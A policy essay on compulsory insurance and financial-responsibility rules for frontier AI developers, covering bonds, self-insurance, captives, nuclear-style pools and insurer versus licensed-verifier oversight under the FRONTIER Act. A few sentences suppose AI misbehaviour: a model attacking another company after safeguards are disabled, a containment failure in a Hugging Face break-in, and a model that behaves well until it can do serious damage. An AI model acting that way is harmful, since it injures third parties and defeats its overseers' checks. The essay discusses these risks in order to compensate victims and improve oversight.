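- A cash deposit or trust puts the firm's own money in someone else's hands before any harm occurs.
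- A parent guarantee obliges the parent company to pay if its subsidiary does not.
- A certificate of self-insurance shows that the firm has passed a test of its accounts. The firm sets no money aside.
- A captive issues the firm a policy, but the firm or its parent owns the captive, so the loss stays within the group.

| Proof | Who bears the loss if the firm is solvent | Money tied up | What happens if the firm goes bankrupt | Which outsider examines the firm |
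|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | Insurer | Little beyond the premium | Insurer pays, unless an exclusion applies | Insurer, for safety |
| Surety bond | Firm | Any collateral the surety demands | Surety pays | Surety, mainly for its finances |
| Letter of credit | Firm | Some of the firm's capacity to borrow | Bank generally pays | Bank, mainly for its finances |
| Deposit or trust | Firm | The full sum | Victims are paid, if the law keeps other creditors away from the money | Nobody |
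| Parent guarantee | Parent | Nothing | Parent pays, if it is solvent | Regulator, through the parent's accounts |
| Self-insurance | Firm | Nothing | Victims compete with other creditors | Regulator, through the firm's accounts |
| Captive | The firm's group | The captive's reserves | Captive pays, if its reserves are large enough | Insurance regulator, for the captive's solvency |

A guarantee from an outside company is reliable only if that company can pay. Alabama held $760,000 in bonds on four coal mines from a surety that failed, and had collected only $127,000 by May 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

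### A $100 million requirement met in three ways

Suppose an AI company has $300 million of its own and must prove it can pay $100 million. It has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. A policy would cost $6 million to $10 million a year at the prices Trout heard from insurers. Assume that a surety charges 2% of the bond and that money on deposit earns 8 percentage points less than it would in the business.

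| | Policy | Surety bond | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $6m–$10m | $2m | $8m in lost earnings |
| Company's cash tied up | None | None, unless the surety wants collateral | $100m |
| Company's loss in a $100m accident | $0 | $100m | $100m |
| Company's yearly gain from halving the risk | Whatever the insurer takes off the premium | $1m | $1m |
| What victims collect after a $350m accident | $350m | $300m–$350m | $300m |

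The bond and the deposit give this company a better incentive to avoid accidents than a policy whose price ignores safety, because the company still pays for its own accidents. But the policy is better for the victims of a very large accident. It adds the insurer's $100 million to the company's $300 million, whereas a deposit only reserves part of the $300 million. The bond adds nothing to the total if the surety holds $100 million of the company's cash as collateral. If the surety holds no collateral and can't collect reimbursement from the company until the victims have been paid, the victims can collect the full $400 million.

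A company with only $30 million could not make the deposit. If it got a bond without collateral, it would risk only its own $30 million, and the surety would lose the other $70 million. A sensible surety would demand collateral or refuse, as small Texas oil producers found when they looked for bonds. So a bond mostly covers firms that could have paid without one but might have avoided doing so.

Bonds also work badly for open-ended costs. An association of state mining regulators told GAO that surety bonds are for "shorter-term, defined obligations", such as regrading a hillside. Polluted water may need treatment indefinitely, so Pennsylvania lets mine operators set up trust funds to pay for it. The cost of an AI accident is more like the cost of treating water, since nobody knows in advance how large the claims will be or how long they will take to arrive.

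(Catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes for AI developers, are closer to insurance despite their name: investors buy them and lose their money if a defined disaster happens.)

### Certificates for oil spills

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes ship operators prove they can pay for a spill, up to their legal liability limit. The duty covers most ships over 300 gross tons that use American ports or waters, and tankers over 100 gross tons. One operator applies to the Coast Guard for a certificate on behalf of everyone responsible for the ship. New applicants must also name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Certificate of Financial Responsibility (COFR)*. An AI law would need a similar rule for foreign developers.

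The statute, *33 USC 2716*, lists insurance, surety bonds, guarantees, letters of credit and self-insurance as possible proof, and lets the Coast Guard decide which are acceptable. But the Coast Guard's rules describe only insurance, a guarantee from a parent or affiliate, and self-insurance. The Coast Guard removed surety bonds from the named methods in 2021 because operators had rarely used them, according to the Federal Register's *Financial Responsibility-Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* (2021). An operator can still propose a bond, but must ask at least 90 days before it needs the certificate.

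The Code of Federal Regulations' *How to establish and maintain evidence of financial responsibility* sets the test for self-insurance. The operator's working capital and its net worth in the United States must each cover the required sum. Working capital is roughly what the operator could turn into cash within a year, after paying its short-term debts. The operator must send the Coast Guard audited accounts every year and report within five days if either figure falls below the required sum.

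An operator with several ships must cover only the one with the highest requirement. If its three ships require $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, it must show $50 million. A parent that guarantees three separate operators, each with one of those ships, must show $100 million. Counting only the highest requirement makes sense if one operator's ships rarely spill oil at the same time. It would be a poor rule for an AI developer with three products built on one model, because a single fault could cause accidents in all of them.

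Victims can claim directly from the insurer or other guarantor. The guarantor can refuse to pay if the operator caused the spill by wilful misconduct, if the operator has a legal defence, or if claims have used up the guaranteed sum. It can't refuse because the operator missed a premium or broke a condition of the policy, which makes this rule stronger than the one for rocket launches. The exception for wilful misconduct could still cause problems in an AI law. If a developer deliberately switched off a model's safeguards for a test and the model then attacked another company, the developer's insurer might argue that this was wilful misconduct.

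A guarantor that wants to cancel must give the Coast Guard and the operator 30 days' written notice, and it remains liable for any spill that begins before the cancellation takes effect. If the operator finds no replacement, the Coast Guard can revoke the certificate. The government can then refuse the ship entry to American waters, detain it or seize it.

Despite these sanctions, some operators failed to report changes in a ship's ownership or finances, and uncertainty about who could pay delayed the response to some spills. The 2021 rules tightened reporting and require a guarantor that cancels to give the reason, if known. One commenter complained that this would turn guarantors into an enforcement arm of the Coast Guard and break their confidentiality agreements with customers, but the Coast Guard kept the requirement. Such a requirement would be even more useful for AI, where an insurer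 might cancel because it had found a danger that the regulator had not.

### California's $5 million for driverless cars

California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to prove that they can pay $5 million in damages. The proof can be insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. The rule text that Autoblog (2014) published had the same sum and three options. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft from January 2026, left both unchanged.

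California adopted its new rules in April 2026, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) confirms that they keep the three forms of proof. The rules also allow companies to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks. In the January draft, the $5 million requirement is the same for a company testing one small car as for one testing a fleet of trucks. It appears to apply to each company, not each vehicle.

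The draft also bars a company from depositing money in place of a bond. This is odd if the aim is to ensure that victims are paid, since the state accepts self-insurance, which sets no money aside. A company may not test without valid proof, and one that relies on a policy or a bond must keep a copy in each test vehicle.

### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

American coal companies must restore the land they mine, and must guarantee the cost before they start. Federal law lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay. To qualify, a company needs a history of solvency and either a credit rating of A or higher, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

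Three of the largest coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. GAO cites a federal estimate that they held about $2 billion of self-bonds at the time, while Insurance Journal (2016) reports $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy*, from Earth Track, reports that bankrupt companies held $2.4 billion of the $3.86 billion of coal self-bonds nationwide, or 62%.

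In 2015 Wyoming found that Alpha had stopped meeting the test and told it to back its $411 million promise with another kind of guarantee, but Alpha entered bankruptcy without doing so. The state then let the company go on mining and accepted a priority claim of $61 million, 15% of the bond, in case it had to be liquidated. Wyoming made a similar deal with Arch, for $75 million of almost $500 million (Public News Service, 2016).

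Wyoming had few good options. A company in financial trouble is the least able to afford a bond or cash deposit, and requiring one may put it out of business, leaving nobody to restore the land. Continued mining at least brought in some money for restoration.

In the end, taxpayers did not lose $2 billion. Alpha replaced its self-bond about 17 months after Wyoming's order, and by October 2017 the federal government reported that all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. But for more than a year, the guarantee on Alpha's mines was worth little when the state might have needed it.

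The test was not obviously too weak on paper. A $411 million self-bond required at least $1.64 billion of tangible net worth, four times as much as the Coast Guard would ask of a ship operator with the same liability. It failed for other reasons:

- The companies' wealth depended on coal, so they got into trouble together when demand fell.
- Each state checked the self-bonds it held itself, and might not know what a company had promised elsewhere. A company with $4 billion of net worth could have promised $800 million in each of three states, or 60% of its net worth in total.
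- Wyoming let a parent company submit a subsidiary's accounts in place of its own. Audubon's *Here's the Ugly Mess Coal's Decline Could Leave Behind* reports that Arch still qualified as it entered bankruptcy for this reason, although it had not met the standard itself since 2012.

GAO advised Congress in 2018 to consider ending self-bonds for coal. Congress had not ended them by February 2026, according to a GAO update. The Bureau of Land Management stopped accepting self-bonds in 2001 for mines that extract metals such as gold and copper.

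### Whether a rich AI developer could vouch for itself

If a law required $20 billion of cover, Alphabet or Microsoft could easily pass an asset test, probably even with the coal rule's 25% cap, which would require $80 billion of tangible net worth. Both also have many sources of income besides selling AI models, so a single accident would probably not stop them from paying.

A developer that sells little except AI is more like a coal company. AI Frontiers expects that a disaster large enough to trigger its proposed catastrophe bonds would also sharply lower the share prices of AI companies. Suppose a developer has a net worth of $30 billion, of which $6 billion is cash and $24 billion is AI chips and shares in other AI companies. It would pass a simple test that required $20 billion of net worth. If its model then caused a disaster that halved the value of AI assets, its net worth would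 fall to $18 billion before it had paid any victims, and it might have to sell chips that few buyers wanted.

The Coast Guard's working capital rule would probably have rejected this developer because it had too little cash. An AI law could go further and count only assets whose value doesn't depend on AI. It could also require the accounts of the company that would be liable, and create a single national record of what each developer has promised.

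The timing of a regulator's intervention matters as much as the test it applies. Wyoming acted when Alpha could no longer afford to replace its self-bond. An AI regulator could ask for a deposit much earlier, for example when a developer's qualifying assets fell below three times the required sum. This would help with a slow decline like coal's, but not with a disaster that destroys a developer's value in a week. Victims of that kind of disaster need money that someone other than the developer already holds.

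### Captives

Trout would not let a developer meet a mandate with its own assets or through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its parent. A captive would do little to correct the developer's mistakes. If executives underestimate a danger, a captive they control will probably underestimate it too. It also has less reason than other insurers to protect its credit rating, because it doesn't need to attract other customers.

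Trout also objects that self-insurance could make it harder for smaller developers to compete. The richest developers would insure themselves, leaving smaller ones to look for cover in a market without its largest customers.

Captives are common and often cheap. Trout notes that large corporations use them to meet other insurance mandates, such as workers' compensation. A captive has lower overheads, avoids an outside insurer's profit margin and can write a policy that fits an unusual business. It also reveals less about the developer to outsiders, which benefits the developer but not the public.

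A captive also avoids some moral hazard, because a rich developer that insures through its own captive still pays for its accidents. Barring captives therefore makes developers safer only if outside insurers do enough to offset the moral hazard their cover creates, a point Trout and the sceptics dispute. If the aim is only to compensate victims, a captive would suffice if it held enough cash beyond the parent's reach.

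A law could also accept captives on conditions, such as requiring them to buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Suppose a developer's captive writes a $100 million policy and passes $90 million of the risk to independent reinsurers. The reinsurers would then have a reason to examine the developer, and victims would no longer depend mainly on the developer's corporate group for payment. The law would have to let victims claim directly from the reinsurers. Otherwise, if the captive failed, the reinsurers' money could go to its other creditors.

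## Who approves the insurer and who checks the AI

A government that requires AI firms to carry insurance must ensure that each insurer can pay claims, and someone has to judge how dangerous each insured system is. Governments have supervised insurers' finances for well over a century, but people still disagree about who should judge the danger of frontier models. One proposal gives the job to the insurers, and another gives it to private auditors licensed by the state.

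### Whether the insurer can pay

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. A state licenses an insurer, inspects its accounts and sets a minimum level of capital, which rises with the risks the insurer takes. If the insurer's capital falls far enough below that minimum, the state generally has to take over the company.

A firm that licensed insurers turn away can use the surplus lines market. Insurers in this market have no licence in the customer's state and sell through specialist brokers. They have much more freedom than licensed insurers to set prices and policy wording, but the state funds that pay some claims when a licensed insurer fails usually do not cover their policies. A non-US insurer can normally sell in this market if it is on a list kept by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which checks its capital and requires it to hold a US trust fund.

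Unusual risks often end up in this market, so AI cover probably will too. Developers might find nobody to buy from if a mandate accepted only licensed insurers, but if it accepted any insurer, the regulator could receive many certificates from companies that no American official supervises closely.

Federal law also allows risk retention groups, which are liability insurers owned by their policyholders. A group needs a full licence from only one state and can then cover members in the others. If AI developers formed a mutual this way, they could choose the state with the lightest rules.

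In the European Union, an insurer licensed in one member state can sell in all of them. An insurer from outside the Union normally needs a European subsidiary, or a branch that can sell only in the country that authorised it. When Britain left the Union, Lloyd's set up a company in Brussels for this reason. Under the Solvency II directive, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

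That standard works poorly for a rare loss that hits many customers at once. In the earlier example, 1,000 businesses use one AI model, and a single fault would cost their insurer €500 million. If the fault has a 1% chance of happening each year, it is more likely than 1 in 200, and the insurer must hold capital against the full €500 million. If the chance is 0.4%, it is less likely than 1 in 200, and the rule, taken alone, would require no capital, although the loss would be just as large.

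Reinsurance lets an insurer sell a policy it could not safely carry alone. Many American states bar an insurer from keeping more than 10% of its surplus at risk on a single exposure. In those states, an insurer with a $1 billion surplus could sell a $500 million policy only by passing at least $400 million of the risk to reinsurers.

When an insurer relies heavily on reinsurance, victims depend on companies they may never have heard of. Alpha, a Danish insurer that sold policies in several European countries, relied heavily on a New Zealand reinsurer called CBL. CBL collapsed in early 2018, and Alpha was bankrupt by May. To guard against this, American regulators let an insurer count cover from an unlicensed foreign reinsurer only if the reinsurer posts collateral or meets other conditions, such as being based in an approved country.

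Checking insurers one at a time may miss the risk that AI causes losses for many policyholders at once. CSIS warns that such losses also defeat the usual method of pooling risks through reinsurance. Ten insurers could each look sound while relying on the same three reinsurers to cover losses from the same model.

### Terms the policy must contain

A solvent insurer may still owe the victim nothing under the terms of the policy. In the earlier example, the building firm whose AI agent schedules cranes has $500,000, and the law requires it to carry $5 million of cover. A falling load causes a passer-by $3 million of losses.

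**The policy must cover the risk the law addresses.** If the firm's policy excludes harm caused by AI, the firm can show a certificate for $5 million and the passer-by still collects only $500,000. One American insurer, W.R. Berkley, already has a clause that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to CSIS. A statute can override such exclusions by prescribing a standard clause, as American trucking law does. Under that clause, the insurer must pay a judgment won by the injured person up to the required sum, whatever the policy excludes, and can then recover the money from the trucking company.

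**The insurer must notify the regulator before it cancels.** Suppose the firm misses a premium, the insurer cancels on Monday, and the load falls on Tuesday. The regulator's records still show a valid policy, but no insurer will pay the passer-by's claim. If cancellation can't take effect until 30 days after the insurer tells the regulator, the policy pays for Tuesday's accident, and the regulator has a month to make the firm find new cover or stop using the agent. The Coast Guard's rule for ships has the same notice period.

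**The victim must be able to claim from the insurer.** Otherwise the insurer owes the money to the firm, which may be bankrupt. Suppose the firm has $500,000 and owes $3 million to the victim and $9 million to other creditors. If the insurer's $3 million is added to the firm's assets, the creditors share $3.5 million against $12 million of debts, and the victim receives $875,000. An English court reached this kind of result in the 1920s, in a case about a man injured by an insolvent motor company, and Parliament changed the law in 1930. European Union law now lets people injured by a car claim directly from its insurer. In many American states, a victim must usually win a judgment against the policyholder first, which can take years.

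### Weil's case for insurers as verifiers

Weil's July 2026 essay is about the second job, judging the AI. It responds to proposals in which the state sets safety goals and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that compete to check developers against those goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets". The policy analyst Dean Ball argues for a version called "private governance", likening it to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

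Weil agrees that private experts can probably judge frontier AI better than a government agency, but objects that under most of these plans, the developer chooses and pays its own IVO, so an IVO that fails a developer may lose a customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities shopped around for the most favorable credit rating, and the rating agencies competed by being lenient. Weil expects IVOs to do the same.

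The government could revoke the licence of an IVO that passes everyone. But officials would need expertise to recognise a lenient assessment, and IVOs were brought in because officials lacked that expertise.

An insurer, by contrast, loses money on claims if it underestimates the danger and loses customers if it overestimates it. Its money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep watching the developer and to demand repairs. Weil would therefore require developers to buy insurance and let the insurer do the verifying. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an outside firm, which would then answer to a client with its own money at risk. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check the insurers' solvency and conduct.

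Insurers would charge more for a system they could not evaluate, so a developer could lower its premium by letting them examine more of it.

Weil draws on two American testing bodies. Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of consumer products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, much as developers would pay IVOs, but Weil thinks this works only when buyers bear the risk, as they do with toasters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is the closer model. Car insurers fund it, and its ratings cover how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, among other things.

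The second example is less encouraging because the institute came decades after the first mandate. According to CSIS, Massachusetts became the first state to require car insurance in 1927, and the institute was founded in 1959. Its funders also mostly insure drivers, not carmakers. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for the insurers of hospitals and banks to test the models their customers use. Requiring only developers to carry insurance would not bring that about.

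Some insurers already do what Weil has in mind, on a small scale. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, requires certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, as a condition of cover, and outside evaluators check every quarter.

### Where the insurer's incentive runs out

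An insurer has less incentive to judge risk accurately when claims are rare. Suppose a $500 million policy has a 1% chance each year of paying out in full. A fair premium, before expenses, is $5 million. A careless insurer that estimates the chance at 0.4% and charges $2 million wins the customer, and has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. By then the managers who set the price may have collected their bonuses and left. The insurer is still a better judge than a rating agency, which never has to pay for the loss, but the insurer may take a very long time to learn from its mistakes.

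The government's job is also harder than Weil suggests. To set the minimum cover, someone has to estimate how much harm a developer could do. To check solvency under a rule like Europe's, a supervisor has to decide whether a model's chance of failing is nearer 1% or 0.4%. Both are judgments about AI, even if they require less detail than certifying a particular model.

Weil concedes that insurers will not price the most extreme risks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An AI catastrophe could cost as much, and no private insurer could pay for it. Like its customer, the insurer would be judgment-proof, and it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

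In practice, the insurer's incentive to prevent losses stops much earlier, at the policy limit. An insurer with a $500 million limit pays the same for a $500 million accident as for a $5 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to demand a precaution that would only reduce losses above that limit.

Weil proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. Disclosure looks the most practical. American insurers already file prices and policy forms with state regulators, and if two insurers published different assessments of the same model, outsiders could ask why. Liability for false assessments would do little if it arose only after a catastrophe, because the insurer would be bankrupt by then. Insurers would have to be penalized beforehand, for example when a regulator discovered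 that one had hidden a failed test. Public oversight would still require expert officials, though for fewer questions.

Weil also argues that many precautions, such as security against theft, containment during tests and monitoring of agents, would both reduce ordinary claims and make a catastrophe less likely. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since it involved weakened safeguards and failed containment. The argument is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is capable of doing serious damage. Weil accepts in a 2024 paper that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely.

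### The reply from supporters of licensed verifiers

Fathom argues that AI changes faster than any law, so a legislature should set a public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Another advantage of an IVO is that its work can cover losses above an insurer's policy limit. A government can order it to examine the risk of an engineered pandemic, which no insurer could afford to cover.

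In response to the comparison with rating agencies, CSIS argues that nobody supervised the agencies, whereas an IVO would need a public licence and could lose it. The Connecticut and Ohio measures forbid an IVO's staff to own shares in, or work for, the companies they verify. An insurer that relied on an IVO's findings would still have its own money at risk, so verification could add to the insurer's checks without replacing them. The CSIS report discloses that Fathom funded it.

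The reply deals with only part of the problem, because a ban on owning shares doesn't address fees, which caused the rating agencies' main conflict of interest. CSIS also overstates the lack of supervision. A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power over the rating agencies, although it came too late to affect many of the worst ratings. CSIS's last point is stronger, but it holds only if the developer has an insurer, which an IVO law without an insurance mandate doesn't guarantee.

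### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs. Only "very large" frontier developers would have to retain one. A developer counts as very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

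The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. The bill defines adequate measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An insurer, by contrast, considers what it may have to pay and has no reason to count benefits to the public.

At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the response is adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

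The bill addresses the conflict of interest but leaves much of it to later regulations. An applicant for an IVO licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. An IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer ignored its advice. For the separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result. It has no explicit ban of this kind for IVOs, and the developer still chooses which IVO to hire.

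Under the bill, an IVO would also be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. If an IVO carelessly passed a model that then caused a regional blackout, businesses could not sue it for their losses.

| | Insurer in Weil's plan | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
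|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Developer | Developer |
| What it loses if it misjudges | Claims up to the policy limit | Possibly its licence |
| Which dangers it has reason to examine | Those likely to produce claims it must pay | Catastrophic risks, as the bill defines them |
| What it can do about a careless developer | Raise the price or refuse cover | Report it to the government |

The amendment Weil wants, which would tie these audits to compulsory insurance, would have to exclude insurance claims from the immunity clause. Otherwise, if an insurer obtained an IVO licence and assessed its own customer's model, a literal reading of the clause could let it refuse to pay victims of a catastrophe. The amendment would also have to specify whether an insurer that earns its premiums from a few AI developers counts as independent of the industry.

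According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. That list does not include insurance, but if a state's insurance law required insurers to audit frontier models, the bill might block that part of the law.

The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill that month, including the independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill was still pending before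 the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### State laws on verifiers

Connecticut is the only state with an IVO law in force or pending. CSIS describes the scheme, which the governor signed into law in June 2026 as part of Public Act 26-100. From 1 July 2027, the Department of Consumer Protection may license up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. The state sets the goals, and the IVOs design the technical tests. Companies can choose whether to take part, and those that pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them, but it does not make them immune. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

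California's SB 813 would have offered developers more, protecting them from tort claims if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state, but Weil reports that it failed in the 2026 session. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August, would create a presumption that a verified developer is not liable for the kind of harm the IVO checked for. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the IVO, or hid a serious risk from it.

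Protections like these would weaken an insurance mandate, because an insurer expects to pay less when victims are less likely to win. If verification cut their chance of winning from certainty to one in ten, the insurer would have a tenth of the financial incentive to inspect the developer. Most of the checking would then fall to an IVO that would lose nothing in an accident. Connecticut's approach weakens the mandate less, because a court can still find a verified company liable on the ordinary evidence.

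## Pools and after-the-fact premiums shared by developers

Insurers might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, which would pay for only a small fraction of the damage from an accident costing tens of billions. Other developers could supply more through a pool, in which firms that create similar risks help to pay when one of them causes more harm than its own insurance covers. The owners of American nuclear reactors already have such a pool, and owe most of the money only after an accident.

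### How American reactor owners stand behind one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 splits the cost of a reactor accident into layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures for 2025:

1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. The owner must buy this cover for each site, not each reactor, from American Nuclear Insurers. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site.
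2. The owners of all the reactors in the pool then share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, each owner can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. This brings the total to just over $16 billion.
4. Above that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The payments in the second layer are retrospective premiums. The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, describes them as premiums "deferred in whole or major part" until an accident creates liability to the public. Until then, the owners keep the money in their businesses.

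Victims may have to wait for their money, however. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so the whole industry pays at most about $2.3 billion a year. If an accident cost $10 billion, the insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would owe the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor, which they could spread over slightly more than four years. Federal rules require each owner to show every year that it could pay one instalment, for example with a letter of credit or from its cash flow.

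No accident has required money from the second layer. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the first layer held $140 million. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. Dozens of other incidents have led to smaller payments. We can learn a good deal from the record since 1957 about how the insurers behave, but not whether reactor owners would pay $15 billion for someone else's accident.

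The worst nuclear accidents could cost far more than the industry would have to pay. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the industry's liability for a similar accident in the United States would stop at $47.8 billion. Critics call this limit a subsidy, because reactor owners do not insure against damage above it. Supporters reply that the system guarantees victims a source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not.

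### Three plans for AI developers

Trout expects that insurers would have to pool their money to offer AI catastrophe cover, which would create a monopoly. Trout's 2024 paper suggests regulating the monopoly's premiums or encouraging developers to insure one another through a mutual. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues develop the idea of a mutual. Theirs would be not-for-profit and would spread good practice, pay for safety research and check on its members. Conventional insurers would contribute expertise but not most of the money.

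The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry point to the company's commercial interest in specialist AI cover. The report's co-authors include Weil and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

The report gives $500 million and about $13 billion as the two layers of nuclear cover. It uses "low tens of billions" for the size of catastrophe that would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay, and it describes the proportions in its diagram of AI layers as illustrative. CSIS's reading is more definite than the text: it takes the report to be sketching about $500 million of private AI cover beneath an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A $20 billion AI pool is a reasonable example, but the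 figure is not based on an estimate of what AI accidents would cost.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe it could not pay for, the law would make the other frontier developers pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay some of the claims on a failed one. Developers would not have to form a mutual insurer, but they might choose to, as many of the largest American law firms have. They could also buy ordinary insurance. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) explains that this would raise the size of loss at which the other developers start to pay.

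Friedman's plan is harsher on the developer that caused the accident than nuclear law would be. In the earlier blackout example, the accident costs other people $30 billion and the developer has $5 billion. Suppose there are six developers, each with $500 million of insurance, and the nuclear-style pool holds $20 billion.

| Who pays | Nuclear-style pool | Friedman's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
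| Developer that caused the blackout | $3.3bn | $5bn |
| The other five developers together | $16.7bn | $24.5bn |
| Government, or the victims themselves | $9.5bn | $0 |

Under the nuclear-style pool, the responsible developer keeps $1.7 billion because it owes only the same share as everyone else. Friedman's plan requires that developer to pay everything it has before the others pay, which limits moral hazard. The others then face a much larger bill, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 would bankrupt them all.

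Friedman is not sure that a developer should always have to go bankrupt before the others pay. The developer might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. The others could instead start paying above a fixed sum, or when an official decided that they should, and the rescued developer could repay them over time. Letting an official decide seems unwise, since every developer in trouble would argue that its research was too valuable to lose.

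Like an insurance mandate, Friedman's plan has little effect if courts rarely hold the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

### A government layer above the pool

CSIS would use federal money only for losses beyond what the industry covers, so that insurers and developers lose money before taxpayers do. It wants Congress to prepare this federal coverage now but introduce it last, once a national incident database has shown what AI losses look like.

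The alternative is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which Congress passed after insurers stopped covering terrorism. Under that scheme the government pays most of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible, and charges the insurer nothing in advance. CSIS prefers the nuclear layers because Trout and colleagues call the terrorism scheme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. (Earlier in the same paper, CSIS describes its own plan as "TRIA-style", after the terrorism act.)

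The term "straight subsidy" is a little unfair, since the government must later recover some of its payments through a surcharge on policyholders. But CSIS's choice still makes sense for AI. An office landlord can do little to stop terrorists, so there is little point in making landlords pay for one another's losses. AI developers control much of the risk they create, and a layer they pay for gives them a reason to reduce it.

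Trout and colleagues suggest that the government require security measures, disclosure and a premium in return. They also suggest that it give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private company could run. They note that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit. The government was bound to profit as long as no accident reached its layer, so the profit doesn't show that the price was right.

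If a nuclear accident's damages exceed the industry's layers of coverage, the law sets out a procedure for Congress to approve more compensation. The Congressional Research Service points out that the law does not specify where the money would come from. This is a weaker commitment than either CSIS or Trout and colleagues suggest when they describe the government as backing those layers. If an AI law copied this procedure, the last $9.5 billion for the blackout's victims would depend on a vote in Congress after the blackout.

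Someone also has to decide whether an event qualifies for payment. CSIS wants the statute to define the type of model failure, the total loss that triggers payment and the official who certifies the event. It cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who argued that the NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, was settled in January 2024.

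### Dividing a $20 billion bill

If six developers split $20 billion equally, each would owe about $3.3 billion, 21 times what the nuclear scheme can charge for one reactor. A company with 21 reactors, roughly the size of the largest American fleet, would owe about as much, but it could pay in instalments of about $520 million a year. An AI law would probably have to allow something similar.

An equal split works for reactors because they are fairly similar, which AI developers are not. The table compares three ways of dividing the bill among six hypothetical developers. The third column gives each developer's share of the total chance that one of them causes such an accident.

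| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Share of the risk | Equal split | Split by revenue | Split by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100bn | 10% | $3.3bn | $10bn | $2bn |
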